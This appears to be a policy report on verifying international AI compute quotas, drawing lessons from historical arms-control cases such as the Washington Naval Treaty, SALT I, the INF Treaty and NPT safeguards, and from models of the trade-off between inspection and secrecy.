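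The comparison may understate what an open state could lose from inspections of AI data centres, because it treats sites owned by civilian firms as harmless to visit. That is reasonable for a civilian power station, but a private AI company may hold the techniques on which its country's lead depends.

### When both states can cheat

In the main model, only one state can arm, and it either arms or does not. Under a compute quota, both states could cheat, and each could hide a few chips or many. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both monitor. The savings from the deal must now reward both of them. Each state's temptation to cheat (δλG − k) is divided by the chance that it would lose the reward by cheating (λ + τ(1 − λ)). A closed deal is possible if the two results add up to no more than δS.

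The condition is much harder to satisfy when both states can arm. Suppose two evenly matched states would each get 45 without a deal and 95 after arming successfully, with the other numbers as before. If only one could arm, a 33 per cent chance of detection would be enough. If both could, each would have to detect 78 per cent of the other's attempts. If one could detect only 63 per cent, the other would have to detect nearly all of its rival's attempts.

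In the extended model, a deal with inspections is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, and impossible if it is too severe for either. The states need not be equally open, but if one can safely admit hardly any inspectors, such a deal is impossible even if the other can safely admit any number.

Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if a state could choose how much to arm, though they do not work this out. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra bombs would matter less. This is consistent with the previous section's finding that generous compute quotas can be easier to agree on than strict ones.

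The model also assumes that successful arming becomes public, because a stronger state wants its rival to know its strength when they bargain. This assumption fits compute less well. A state that used hidden chips to speed up its research or find weaknesses in foreign computer networks might prefer to say nothing. It would then keep both the advantage and the rewards of the agreement, so the monitor would need a higher chance of detection to deter it.

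### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The most recent case Coe and Vaynman use to test their theory is the long confrontation between the United States and Iraq over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States still invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and proved it, avoiding the war.

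Unilateral monitoring could not have supported such a deal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had come very close to building a nuclear one. It kept its experts after the war, so a new attempt might have succeeded quickly. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards Iraq hid parts of it, along with most of its biological programme. These came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 2002 the American belief that Iraq still had active programmes rested almost entirely on presumption, but Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of evidence proved little.

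Inspections could have settled the matter, but only if they reached the places that Saddam most needed to protect. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier teams of United Nations inspectors and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request might endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

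The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are strong evidence that Iraq had other reasons to fear inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the two countries would have avoided war without the trade-off is less certain, because Washington would still have had to accept proof of disarmament from a government it was trying to remove. Their model also assumes that the monitor knows how much openness would harm the host, but American officials were largely unaware of this harm. A misunderstanding that better-informed officials could have avoided may therefore be partly to blame.

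The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, not the United States. In principle, a neutral body can avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether the host has complied. But this does little to reassure a host that believes, as Iraq did with good reason, that its enemy has agents on the team.

### Where AI data centres fall

Two measures developed by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the mathematician's symbols more concrete. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies them to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability raises the floor because inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. High integration lowers the ceiling because a close look exposes more secrets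 unrelated to the agreement.

Ballistic missiles in silos are a favourable case for inspection because they are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything civilian. Biotechnology is very unfavourable, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of valuable commercial processes. Daley places the compute used for advanced AI between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at the same time.

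AI data centres are therefore close to biotechnology in their integration. Their distinguishability depends on what the agreement limits. An observer can recognise a large AI data centre from outside but cannot tell whether its chips are being used to run a chatbot or to choose targets for an air force. An agreement that banned only military AI would require inspectors to examine what the chips were being used for. Under a quota on all AI chips, whatever their use, inspectors would instead need to tell AI chips from other equipment, and AI data centres from other buildings, which is easier for large sites than for small ones.

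Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the world wars, when governments could not distinguish civilian vehicle production from preparations for war. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Spies might have been able to check such a ban without inspections, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A national compute quota involves a milder form of the same trade-off, because it restricts civilian AI so that military AI can be counted.

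The form of the quota also affects how much inspectors would see. To verify a cap on training runs, they need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. That may include how heavily operators use the chips and what passes through the network. Daley warns that a monitor with this information could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. A cap on chips held therefore probably has a higher ceiling than a cap on training runs.

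An agreement on compute quotas would have to deal with military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack and that imperfect transparency can be enough. This defence is weaker for chips, because a bomb programme needs material from large plants that inspectors can watch, whereas a chip works just as well after it is moved from a commercial data centre to an army base.

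### Better monitoring and better spying

Better technology might make agreements easier to reach by letting monitors see more with less access. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman finds that this depends largely on whether the technology needs the host's cooperation. Small, cheap satellites make agreements easier because they work without that cooperation and can raise the chance of detection without giving the monitor anything it could not have obtained anyway.

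When a tool operates inside the host's territory, the monitor must also be able to limit what it collects and prove that limit to the host. Vaynman calls this requirement demonstrable control. A fixed camera with a set resolution meets it quite well. A human inspector meets it less well, since the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. AI software that analyses inspection data meets it very badly, because the host cannot tell what the software might infer from apparently harmless details, and the monitor will not explain its algorithms, which are also secret. AI can also help a state cheat, for instance by generating false satellite images. On balance, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that small satellites will make agreements more likely and AI will make them less likely.

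Daley extends this argument into a feedback loop in which a better monitor can leave less room for agreement. In the example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute, without capping them. A series of these reports could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers. The host must also consider what better software might extract from the same records years later, so it shares less. The monitor then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which worries the host further.

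In the numerical example, whether this would happen depends on how much the host loses for each gain in detection. Suppose new software doubles both the violations inspectors detect and the military information they collect. The host's loss per unit of detection is unchanged, and the monitor can reach the floor with half as many visits. If the software doubles detection but triples the military information collected, the loss in the middle row of the table rises from 1 point to 1.5, and the range of workable detection levels shrinks from 36–70 per cent to 38–50 per cent.

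Software can also leave inspectors with less to reveal, if it can work out a host's secrets from satellite images and public records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* makes this point about military bases, whose location is not worth hiding once commercial satellites have photographed them. Daley does not compare the sizes of these effects. The feedback loop is a plausible danger, but nobody has observed it, and no government has yet monitored a compute agreement.

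### Who decides how much verification is enough?

In the model, the floor depends on the temptation to cheat and the chance of success. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that judgements about both depend on political beliefs about the rival, the weapons and international relations. American verification standards changed with those beliefs. In the first decade of the Cold War, opponents of arms control demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, strategists around Harvard and MIT proposed an "adequate" standard, under which a state needs to detect only militarily significant violations, early enough to prevent harm. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because its officials believed that even low-level cheating could give Moscow an advantage. Some of them demanded on-site inspections because they were confident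 that Moscow would refuse.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the long argument over banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither side based its number on seismology. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observes that Washington kept asking what was the least verification it could accept, while Moscow asked what was the most it could tolerate. These are the floor and the ceiling, but governments set them under pressure from interested parties. Leading figures at the American weapons laboratories, which wanted to go on testing, encouraged their staff to devise ways Moscow might evade a ban, such as muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but experts disagreed about whether a state could use it without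 being caught.

Between 1982 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two treaties on nuclear explosions that they had both observed since 1977. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, find that the talks produced useful new procedures but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. Gallagher (2003), in *The Politics of Verification*, examines test ban talks under presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton and concludes that the usual American assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder to reach.

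Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics obstructs agreements so much only because the trade-off is usually severe. Each state refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks, so those hawks keep objecting. Without the trade-off, the inspected state could grant whatever access they asked for. A belief in military superiority does not rule out agreements either, since even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do so at the lowest cost.

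This is a good answer to hawks who sincerely doubt that the rival will comply, but not to people who oppose the limit itself. When Americans debated a comprehensive test ban in 1999, much of the public argument was about the risk of undetected tests. But according to Gallagher, some opponents privately wanted the United States to be free to test again, and some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president. Unlimited access to Russian test sites would not have won over either group.

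The two explanations are compatible. Political beliefs help determine how much detection a government demands, and the host's secrets limit how much detection the host can allow. Politics may have more influence over a compute quota than over a missile treaty. Military planners have decades of experience judging what a hundred extra missiles could do, but there is no settled view of what a rival could do with 100,000 extra H100-equivalents, so an opponent of a quota could call that number negligible or decisive, whichever helped their case.

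Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that an earlier obstacle is political will, because governments will not work out the details of inspection until they are serious about making a deal. They must first believe that failing to reach one would be very harmful, and Cold War leaders were convinced of this only by the Cuban missile crisis. Each government also worries that if it seems too eager, its rival will demand concessions in other disputes. At present, this reluctance explains the absence of a compute quota better than the trade-off does, since there is no sign that Washington or Beijing has proposed one for the other to refuse.

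## Have rivals accepted unequal arms limits, and how could they check them?

Rival powers have accepted unequal limits on major weapons at least twice. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain, and in 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. Neither agreement provided for inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did, but it set equal limits by requiring both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered. Talks on armies and aircraft between the world wars, and on troops in Europe during the Cold War, produced no agreement.

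| Case | Ratio | What states could see unaided | Inspections | Who feared exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Large ships under construction | None | The United States | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed in 1936 |
| Interwar talks on land and air forces | None | Little that separated military from civilian capacity | France wanted them, Britain refused | Britain | No agreement |
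| SALT I, 1972 | About 1.4 to 1 in missile launchers, in Moscow's favour | Silos and submarines | None | Both, in earlier talks | Five-year term, then a treaty with equal ceilings |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Zero each, after unequal cuts | Fixed sites, but not mobile missiles reliably | At listed sites and one factory gate on each side | Both | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| European force reductions, 1973–1989 | Equal ceilings proposed | Bases and units, but not exact troop numbers | In dispute | The Warsaw Pact | No agreement |

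### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that governments then regarded as the main measure of naval power. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan therefore accepted 60% of the American or British limit, and France and Italy each accepted a third. The signatories also had to agree on how to measure tonnage, and chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or spare water for its boilers.

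Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, based the ratio on existing fleets. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, explains that Hughes expected endless escalation if each government argued from its own needs. He opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25. The US Navy's General Board wanted twice Japan's strength to offset Japan's geographic advantage in the Pacific. The Japanese delegation wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, but Hughes offered six.

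Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons in return for limits on Pacific bases. The three Pacific powers promised not to strengthen bases or fortifications on many of their islands, including the American possessions nearest to Japan. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in north-east Asia to set against the American lead in battleships. Washington gave up little, because senior senators had already said that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans.

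Hughes also knew roughly how far Japan would go, because a secret American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's cables. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Washington and London. They were to seek a ratio of 10 to 7, then fall back to 10 to 6.5, and then to 10 to 6 if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze their Pacific defences. Yardley's office decoded the message on 2 December, according to the Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, and the final treaty closely resembled the third position.

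Popular histories give the cables much of the credit for this result, but Markle doubts it. Hughes hardly moved from his opening proposal, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was independently reporting that Japan's government wanted a deal. The cables probably made Hughes more confident in a plan he already had. They revealed the worst ratio Japan would accept, but not whether Japan would keep to it.

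A state that expects to fall further behind can gain from a ratio it dislikes, and Japan had its own reasons to accept one. Naval construction was consuming as much as a third of its national budget. In a cable of 1 December, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, warned that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was refusing. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also saw that a treaty would make the American fleet less of a threat by shrinking it.

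The treaty contained no right of inspection, but it required each government to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship was. The governments expected to notice an unreported ship. Builders worked on these ships in the open for years, and Coe and Vaynman quote British, French and American officials who thought it very hard to build one in secret. Each ship was also a large share of a country's quota. Japan's quota allowed nine battleships at the maximum of 35,000 tons each, so one extra would have exceeded it by 11 per cent.

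Foreign observers were less able to judge what was inside a ship. The British Admiralty accepted that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought a large one would be noticeable. Codebreaking supplied some of the missing information. According to Markle, an intercepted Japanese naval code later revealed that the modernised battleship *Nagato* had a speed of 26 knots, and the United States designed its next battleships to reach 27.

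In a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, the powers extended the halt in battleship building through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). In December 1934 Japan, which by then demanded equality, gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Maurer notes that Japan also cheated on its naval commitments, but the ratio ended because Japan openly withdrew, not because anyone discovered a secret fleet.

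### Why armies and aircraft were harder

The same governments discussed limits on land and air forces and agreed on none. A country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. British officials complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Spies could count an air force's existing aircraft but couldn't tell how many it could have six months into a war.

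Inspectors could have helped check unequal limits. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the system had worked. Germany accepted a very unequal limit and very intrusive inspection, but it had lost the war and had little choice. France wanted inspections in any general agreement because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would remain weaker.

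Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The Admiralty told the Cabinet in 1932 that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack. If inspectors had exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might have concluded that the promise was worthless. The United States also opposed inspections, partly because Japan might have learned too much about American defences in the Philippines.

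Britain and the United States were open societies, so the case complicates the argument that closed states have the most to lose from inspections. Other states thought Britain was stronger than it was, and Britain worried that inspections would reveal its weakness, even to a friendly state. Any state that benefits from being overestimated has a reason to keep inspectors out, whatever its political system.

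### SALT I and the things it left uncounted

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021), the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement also allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones, but each side had to retire older launchers as it approached those limits. NATO (1973) put the combined ceilings at 1,710 for the United States and 2,359 for the Soviet Union.

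The United States accepted the lower number because the agreement did not limit most of its advantages. A Department of Defense history attributes the disparity to the American lead in technology, including more warheads, which the agreement did not limit. According to American briefing notes at the National Security Archive, American submarines were also quieter, could spend more time on patrol and had longer-range missiles. The agreement also did not cover bombers.

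The freeze also blocked little that the United States had planned to build. Washington had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). Without the unequal ceiling, the Soviet lead would therefore probably have been larger. CIA director James Schlesinger later told the president that SALT I had slowed the growth of Soviet forces, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

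Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement locked in a 4 to 1 Soviet advantage in payload, the weight that missiles can carry, and left Moscow free to fit more warheads, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviet Union did put multiple warheads on its large missiles later in the decade. An advantage outside the treaty can make an unequal ratio acceptable at the start, but the treaty does not preserve that advantage. A follower that accepted a smaller compute quota because it had better algorithms would risk losing its advantage in the same way.

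The ratio remained politically awkward. In a briefing reproduced by CVCE (2003), an archive of European history, an American official said that Washington had "always rejected the argument" that it had accepted numerical inferiority. The next treaty, SALT II, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, though the United States never ratified it. The Soviet Union also refused to accept inferiority in missile defences. Maurer recounts that the Pentagon wanted four defensive sites for every Soviet one, but Moscow insisted on equality and President Richard Nixon concluded that it would accept nothing else.

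Each side relied only on its own monitoring to verify the Interim Agreement. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or other national technical means of verification, or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. This evidently worried the American delegation, which stressed that the ban should apply to submarines in port or being fitted out.

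The need for verification also determined what the agreement limited. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. They left out mobile land-based missiles. The United States had wanted to ban these because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union objected, and the United States could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

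Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with an American proposal of 1964 to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences. The proposal required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused to admit. American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972, better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. The satellites are a persuasive explanation for the lack of inspections in SALT I, but a weaker one for why the Soviet Union agreed to it, because the balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left Moscow behind in numbers, whereas in 1972 it was ahead.

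### Why Moscow admitted inspectors in 1987

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to comply, more than twice as many as the United States, which destroyed 846. Because both sides had to reach zero, the negotiators did not have to choose a ratio. The ban also made verification simpler in one respect, because inspectors could treat any banned missile found after the deadline as a violation without counting the others.

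Satellites alone could not verify this treaty, because the missiles were small and crews could move their launchers at night. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which Moscow refused. As a deal became likelier, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn if they had the same right. The officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because in theory it covered even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no inspections at all.

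The final treaty instead allowed inspections at missile sites, some at short notice, and permanent monitoring at the gate of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked like the banned SS-20 and had an identical first stage, so American inspectors used an X-ray device to measure the second stage without opening the canister.

The narrower inspections reduced the danger to Soviet secrets, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how great that danger was. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting, Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been "an effort to hide our weaknesses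 and inadequacies". Inspections threatened the generals' reputations more than the country's safety, and they gave Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a way to monitor his own arms industry. By April 1987 he was offering more intrusive inspections than Washington would accept, though some of the offers were probably bluffs.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that agreement became possible once both governments judged the transparency–security trade-off to be mild. The Politburo records support this, but they also show that the judgment depended heavily on who was making it. The Soviet Union was as closed as before, and its missile factories held the same secrets. Gorbachev also wanted to relieve a strained economy and improve relations with the West, which may have made him more willing to believe that inspections were safe. A government's objections to inspection can therefore change faster than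 its secrets do. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### The missing starting count in Europe

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over mutual force reductions in central Europe. NATO proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, and by 1978 the Pact had accepted equal ceilings in principle. The talks still failed, largely because the two sides could not agree on how many troops the Pact already had.

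In 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops, but NATO estimated that it had more than 950,000. NATO had about 790,000. Under a limit of 700,000 for each side, the Pact would have had to remove about 105,000 troops by its own count and NATO about 90,000, a nearly equal exchange. By NATO's count, the Pact had to remove at least 250,000. If the Pact had withdrawn 105,000 as promised, Western governments would have believed it was still about 150,000 over the limit.

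Some of the difference between NATO's and the Pact's troop figures may have come from definitions, since uniformed soldiers in the East did work that civilians did in the West. Satellites could show barracks and tanks but not how many men were on a unit's payroll. The Pact also could not accept NATO's figure without admitting that its own declaration was false. In 1985 NATO offered to set aside the dispute over numbers in return for extensive inspections, but the Pact rejected them as excessive. A successor treaty in 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other large equipment, which inspectors could count more easily than men.

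SALT I's Interim Agreement had avoided the problem by forbidding both sides to start building more land-based launchers, without stating how many either had. Moscow therefore never had to confirm the American estimate that it had 1,618. This worked because a new silo was easy to see. A freeze on something less visible would let each side keep whatever it had already hidden.

For compute, agreeing on a starting count would probably be closer to the Vienna problem. Suppose China has 1.4 million H100-equivalents that nobody disputes, plus an unknown number of smuggled ones, and an agreement gives it a quota of 2 million. If Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling (290,000) is right, China could add about 300,000, but if the high estimate (1.6 million) is right, it would have to give up a million. Beijing could not settle the count by declaring a number, because the chips Washington is unsure about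 are the ones Beijing might leave out. Declaring the smuggled chips could also expose the companies that bought them.

### Visibility, cost and status

Five cases are too few to show which conditions make unequal limits possible. The agreements that succeeded covered large, very expensive things such as battleships and missile silos. These were hard to hide from rivals, and governments had good reason to stop paying for them, so it is difficult to tell whether visibility or cost mattered more.

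The naval treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, which were smaller warships, but not their total tonnage. It did not limit the number of submarines either, although the Admiralty expected to hear soon if a rival built one. A weapon's visibility may therefore have been necessary for limiting it without inspectors, but it was clearly not sufficient. Coe and Vaynman find little support in the records for another explanation, that governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

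Offsetting advantages probably explain the unequal ratios at least as well as visibility does. Japan accepted a 1.7 to 1 disadvantage and got weaker American bases in return, while the United States accepted a 1.4 to 1 disadvantage but kept its lead in warheads. In both cases, American negotiators also agreed to limits on things they did not expect to build.

Concerns about status limited how long states would accept unequal limits. Japan eventually demanded parity, and the United States sought equal ceilings as soon as it negotiated a longer-lasting treaty. Better verification could not have satisfied either country, because both objected to the ratio itself. China might likewise reject an 8 to 1 quota even if it were certain that the United States would comply. A short agreement, or one that narrowed the ratio over time, might be easier to accept.

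None of the five cases combines unequal ceilings with on-site inspections, so a compute quota that needed both would have no close precedent among them. The unequal agreements relied on unilateral monitoring, while inspectors under the INF Treaty checked an equal ban. Inspectors did verify unequal limits in Germany after the First World War, but the victors had imposed those limits. The ratio in a compute quota would also probably be several times larger than the one Japan accepted.

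### How far chips resemble battleships

Like capital ships, the largest AI data centres are expensive and take time to build, and outsiders can often see the construction. If most of the important compute had to be in such data centres, a state might be able to accept a quota without inspectors, as the naval powers did.

The comparison fails for smaller sites. To exceed its quota by 11 per cent, Japan had to build at least one enormous ship. A state with a quota of 2 million H100-equivalents could exceed it by the same proportion with about 220,000 more, spread across 100 buildings of 2,200 each. A rival might find several of them and still not know the total. Unlike half a battleship, each building would also be useful before the rest were finished.

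AI hardware also changes faster than warships did. The 1922 naval treaty generally let a government replace a capital ship only after 20 years, so its ratio still applied to much the same fleets a decade later. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so a compute quota would need frequent revision, and governments could reopen the argument over the ratio each time.

SALT I made verification easier by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could see. An AI treaty might similarly limit the number of large data centres or their power supply. But SALT I's limit on launchers left both sides free to add warheads, and a limit on power would encourage each side to get more computing from every watt. The state with the more efficient chips, at present the United States, would then have a larger lead in compute than the treaty's ratio implied, even if both sides complied.

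## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal inspection burden show?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the longest-running example of unequal inspection. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The other members must open their civil nuclear industries to the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the five choose what to open to inspection. Several advanced industrial countries opposed this arrangement in the late 1960s and later accepted it, so the treaty is good evidence of what a state wants in return for accepting more inspection than its competitors. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the two main rivals of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted the treaty together and neither had to accept inspection.

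### Who has to admit inspectors

The five nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for civil nuclear material. The model agreement, INFCIRC/153 (in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*), covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, from the point where uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state keeps accounts of what enters, leaves and remains in each part of a plant. Inspectors check those accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

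The five nuclear powers sign voluntary offer agreements instead. Each offers some of its civil facilities for inspection, and the IAEA selects a few. The agency has little reason to inspect more, because a state that already has bombs does not need to divert fuel from a power station to make one.

The table's counts of facilities under safeguards come from the annex to the IAEA's annual report for 2023 and include planned and closing plants as well as working ones. The last column covers the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. The yearly survey of nuclear disarmament from Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) describes how the five powers' protocols differ.

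| State | Facilities under safeguards | Wider access under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 126 | Yes |
| Germany | 65 | Yes |
| South Korea | 46 | Yes |
| Brazil | 23 | No protocol |
| France | 3 | Limited |
| Britain | 3 | Limited |
| China | 2 | None |
| United States | 1 | Similar to that in states without nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 1 | None |

Japan has more than 12 times as many facilities under safeguards as the five nuclear powers combined. China operates more than 50 power reactors, but only one, a high-temperature reactor in Shandong, is on the IAEA's list. The other Chinese facility on the list is a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi. In France, according to Hiroshima Prefecture, 17 facilities were open to the IAEA in 2024, and its inspectors made ten visits to three of them. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300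 sites that year.

Inspections also establish much less in the nuclear powers than in other states. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows. Inspectors see only a sample of facilities from a list that the host state draws up and can later shorten, so they cannot determine how much nuclear material the country has.

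### The industrial objection

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty but left the article on inspection blank because they could not agree on it. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries and expected to compete for export orders. Both feared that foreign inspectors would learn the designs of their reactors and fuel plants, and that visits would interrupt production. American and British competitors would face neither problem.

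The members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, also complained that Euratom already had its own inspectors and they did not want a second set. France intended to stay outside the treaty, so IAEA inspections would also have divided the community by applying to every member except France. The Soviet Union objected that if only Euratom did the inspections, America's allies would be inspecting themselves.

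Some of the resistance was about national status rather than trade secrets. Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's finance minister, compared the treaty to a Versailles of cosmic dimensions. Some politicians in Bonn and Tokyo also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and commercial secrecy was a more respectable public argument. But German researchers at Karlsruhe put serious work into designing a less intrusive form of inspection, which suggests that the worry about trade secrets was at least partly sincere.

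### What the objectors received

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not follow until the 1980s. The offers addressed the complaint about unfair competition in principle, but inspection has remained far from equal, since the only American facility on the IAEA's recent lists is a storage site.

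The Karlsruhe researchers did more to reduce the burden by proposing that inspectors measure the flow of nuclear material at a few agreed "strategic points" rather than examine the whole plant. Both the treaty's preamble and INFCIRC/153 incorporate this principle.

Suppose an enrichment plant receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It ships 123 kg of reactor fuel material containing 4 per cent uranium-235 and stores 877 kg of waste containing 0.25 per cent. About 7.1 kg of uranium-235 goes in and the same amount comes out. Inspectors can confirm this by weighing and sampling material at the entrance, the exit and the store, without looking at the machines in between. However, the accounts would also balance if the operator secretly fed in extra uranium and removed the extra product between visits, so inspectors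 also need a way to check for undeclared flows.

INFCIRC/153 also limits what inspectors may learn and what they may do with it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' text, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises instead of taking a copy. A state can also reject individual inspectors, so West Germany did not have to admit anyone from the Soviet bloc.

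Iran has since used the right to reject inspectors against the IAEA. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Iran refused several in September 2023. In August 2025 it objected to two more, who had taken documents from its Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna after a visit that May. The IAEA had returned the documents within two weeks. A safeguard against industrial espionage can also help a state under suspicion obstruct inspections. A compute agreement that let hosts veto inspectors would have the same weakness. INFCIRC/153 deals with this weakness only by letting the IAEA's governing board consider repeated refusals.

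The last major concession was about who would do the inspecting. The IAEA must make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid duplicating its work, but the agency still takes independent measurements. In 1973 the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons signed a joint agreement under which Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their findings. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975. Japan, which insisted on terms as good as Euratom's, followed in 1976, eight years after the treaty opened for signature.

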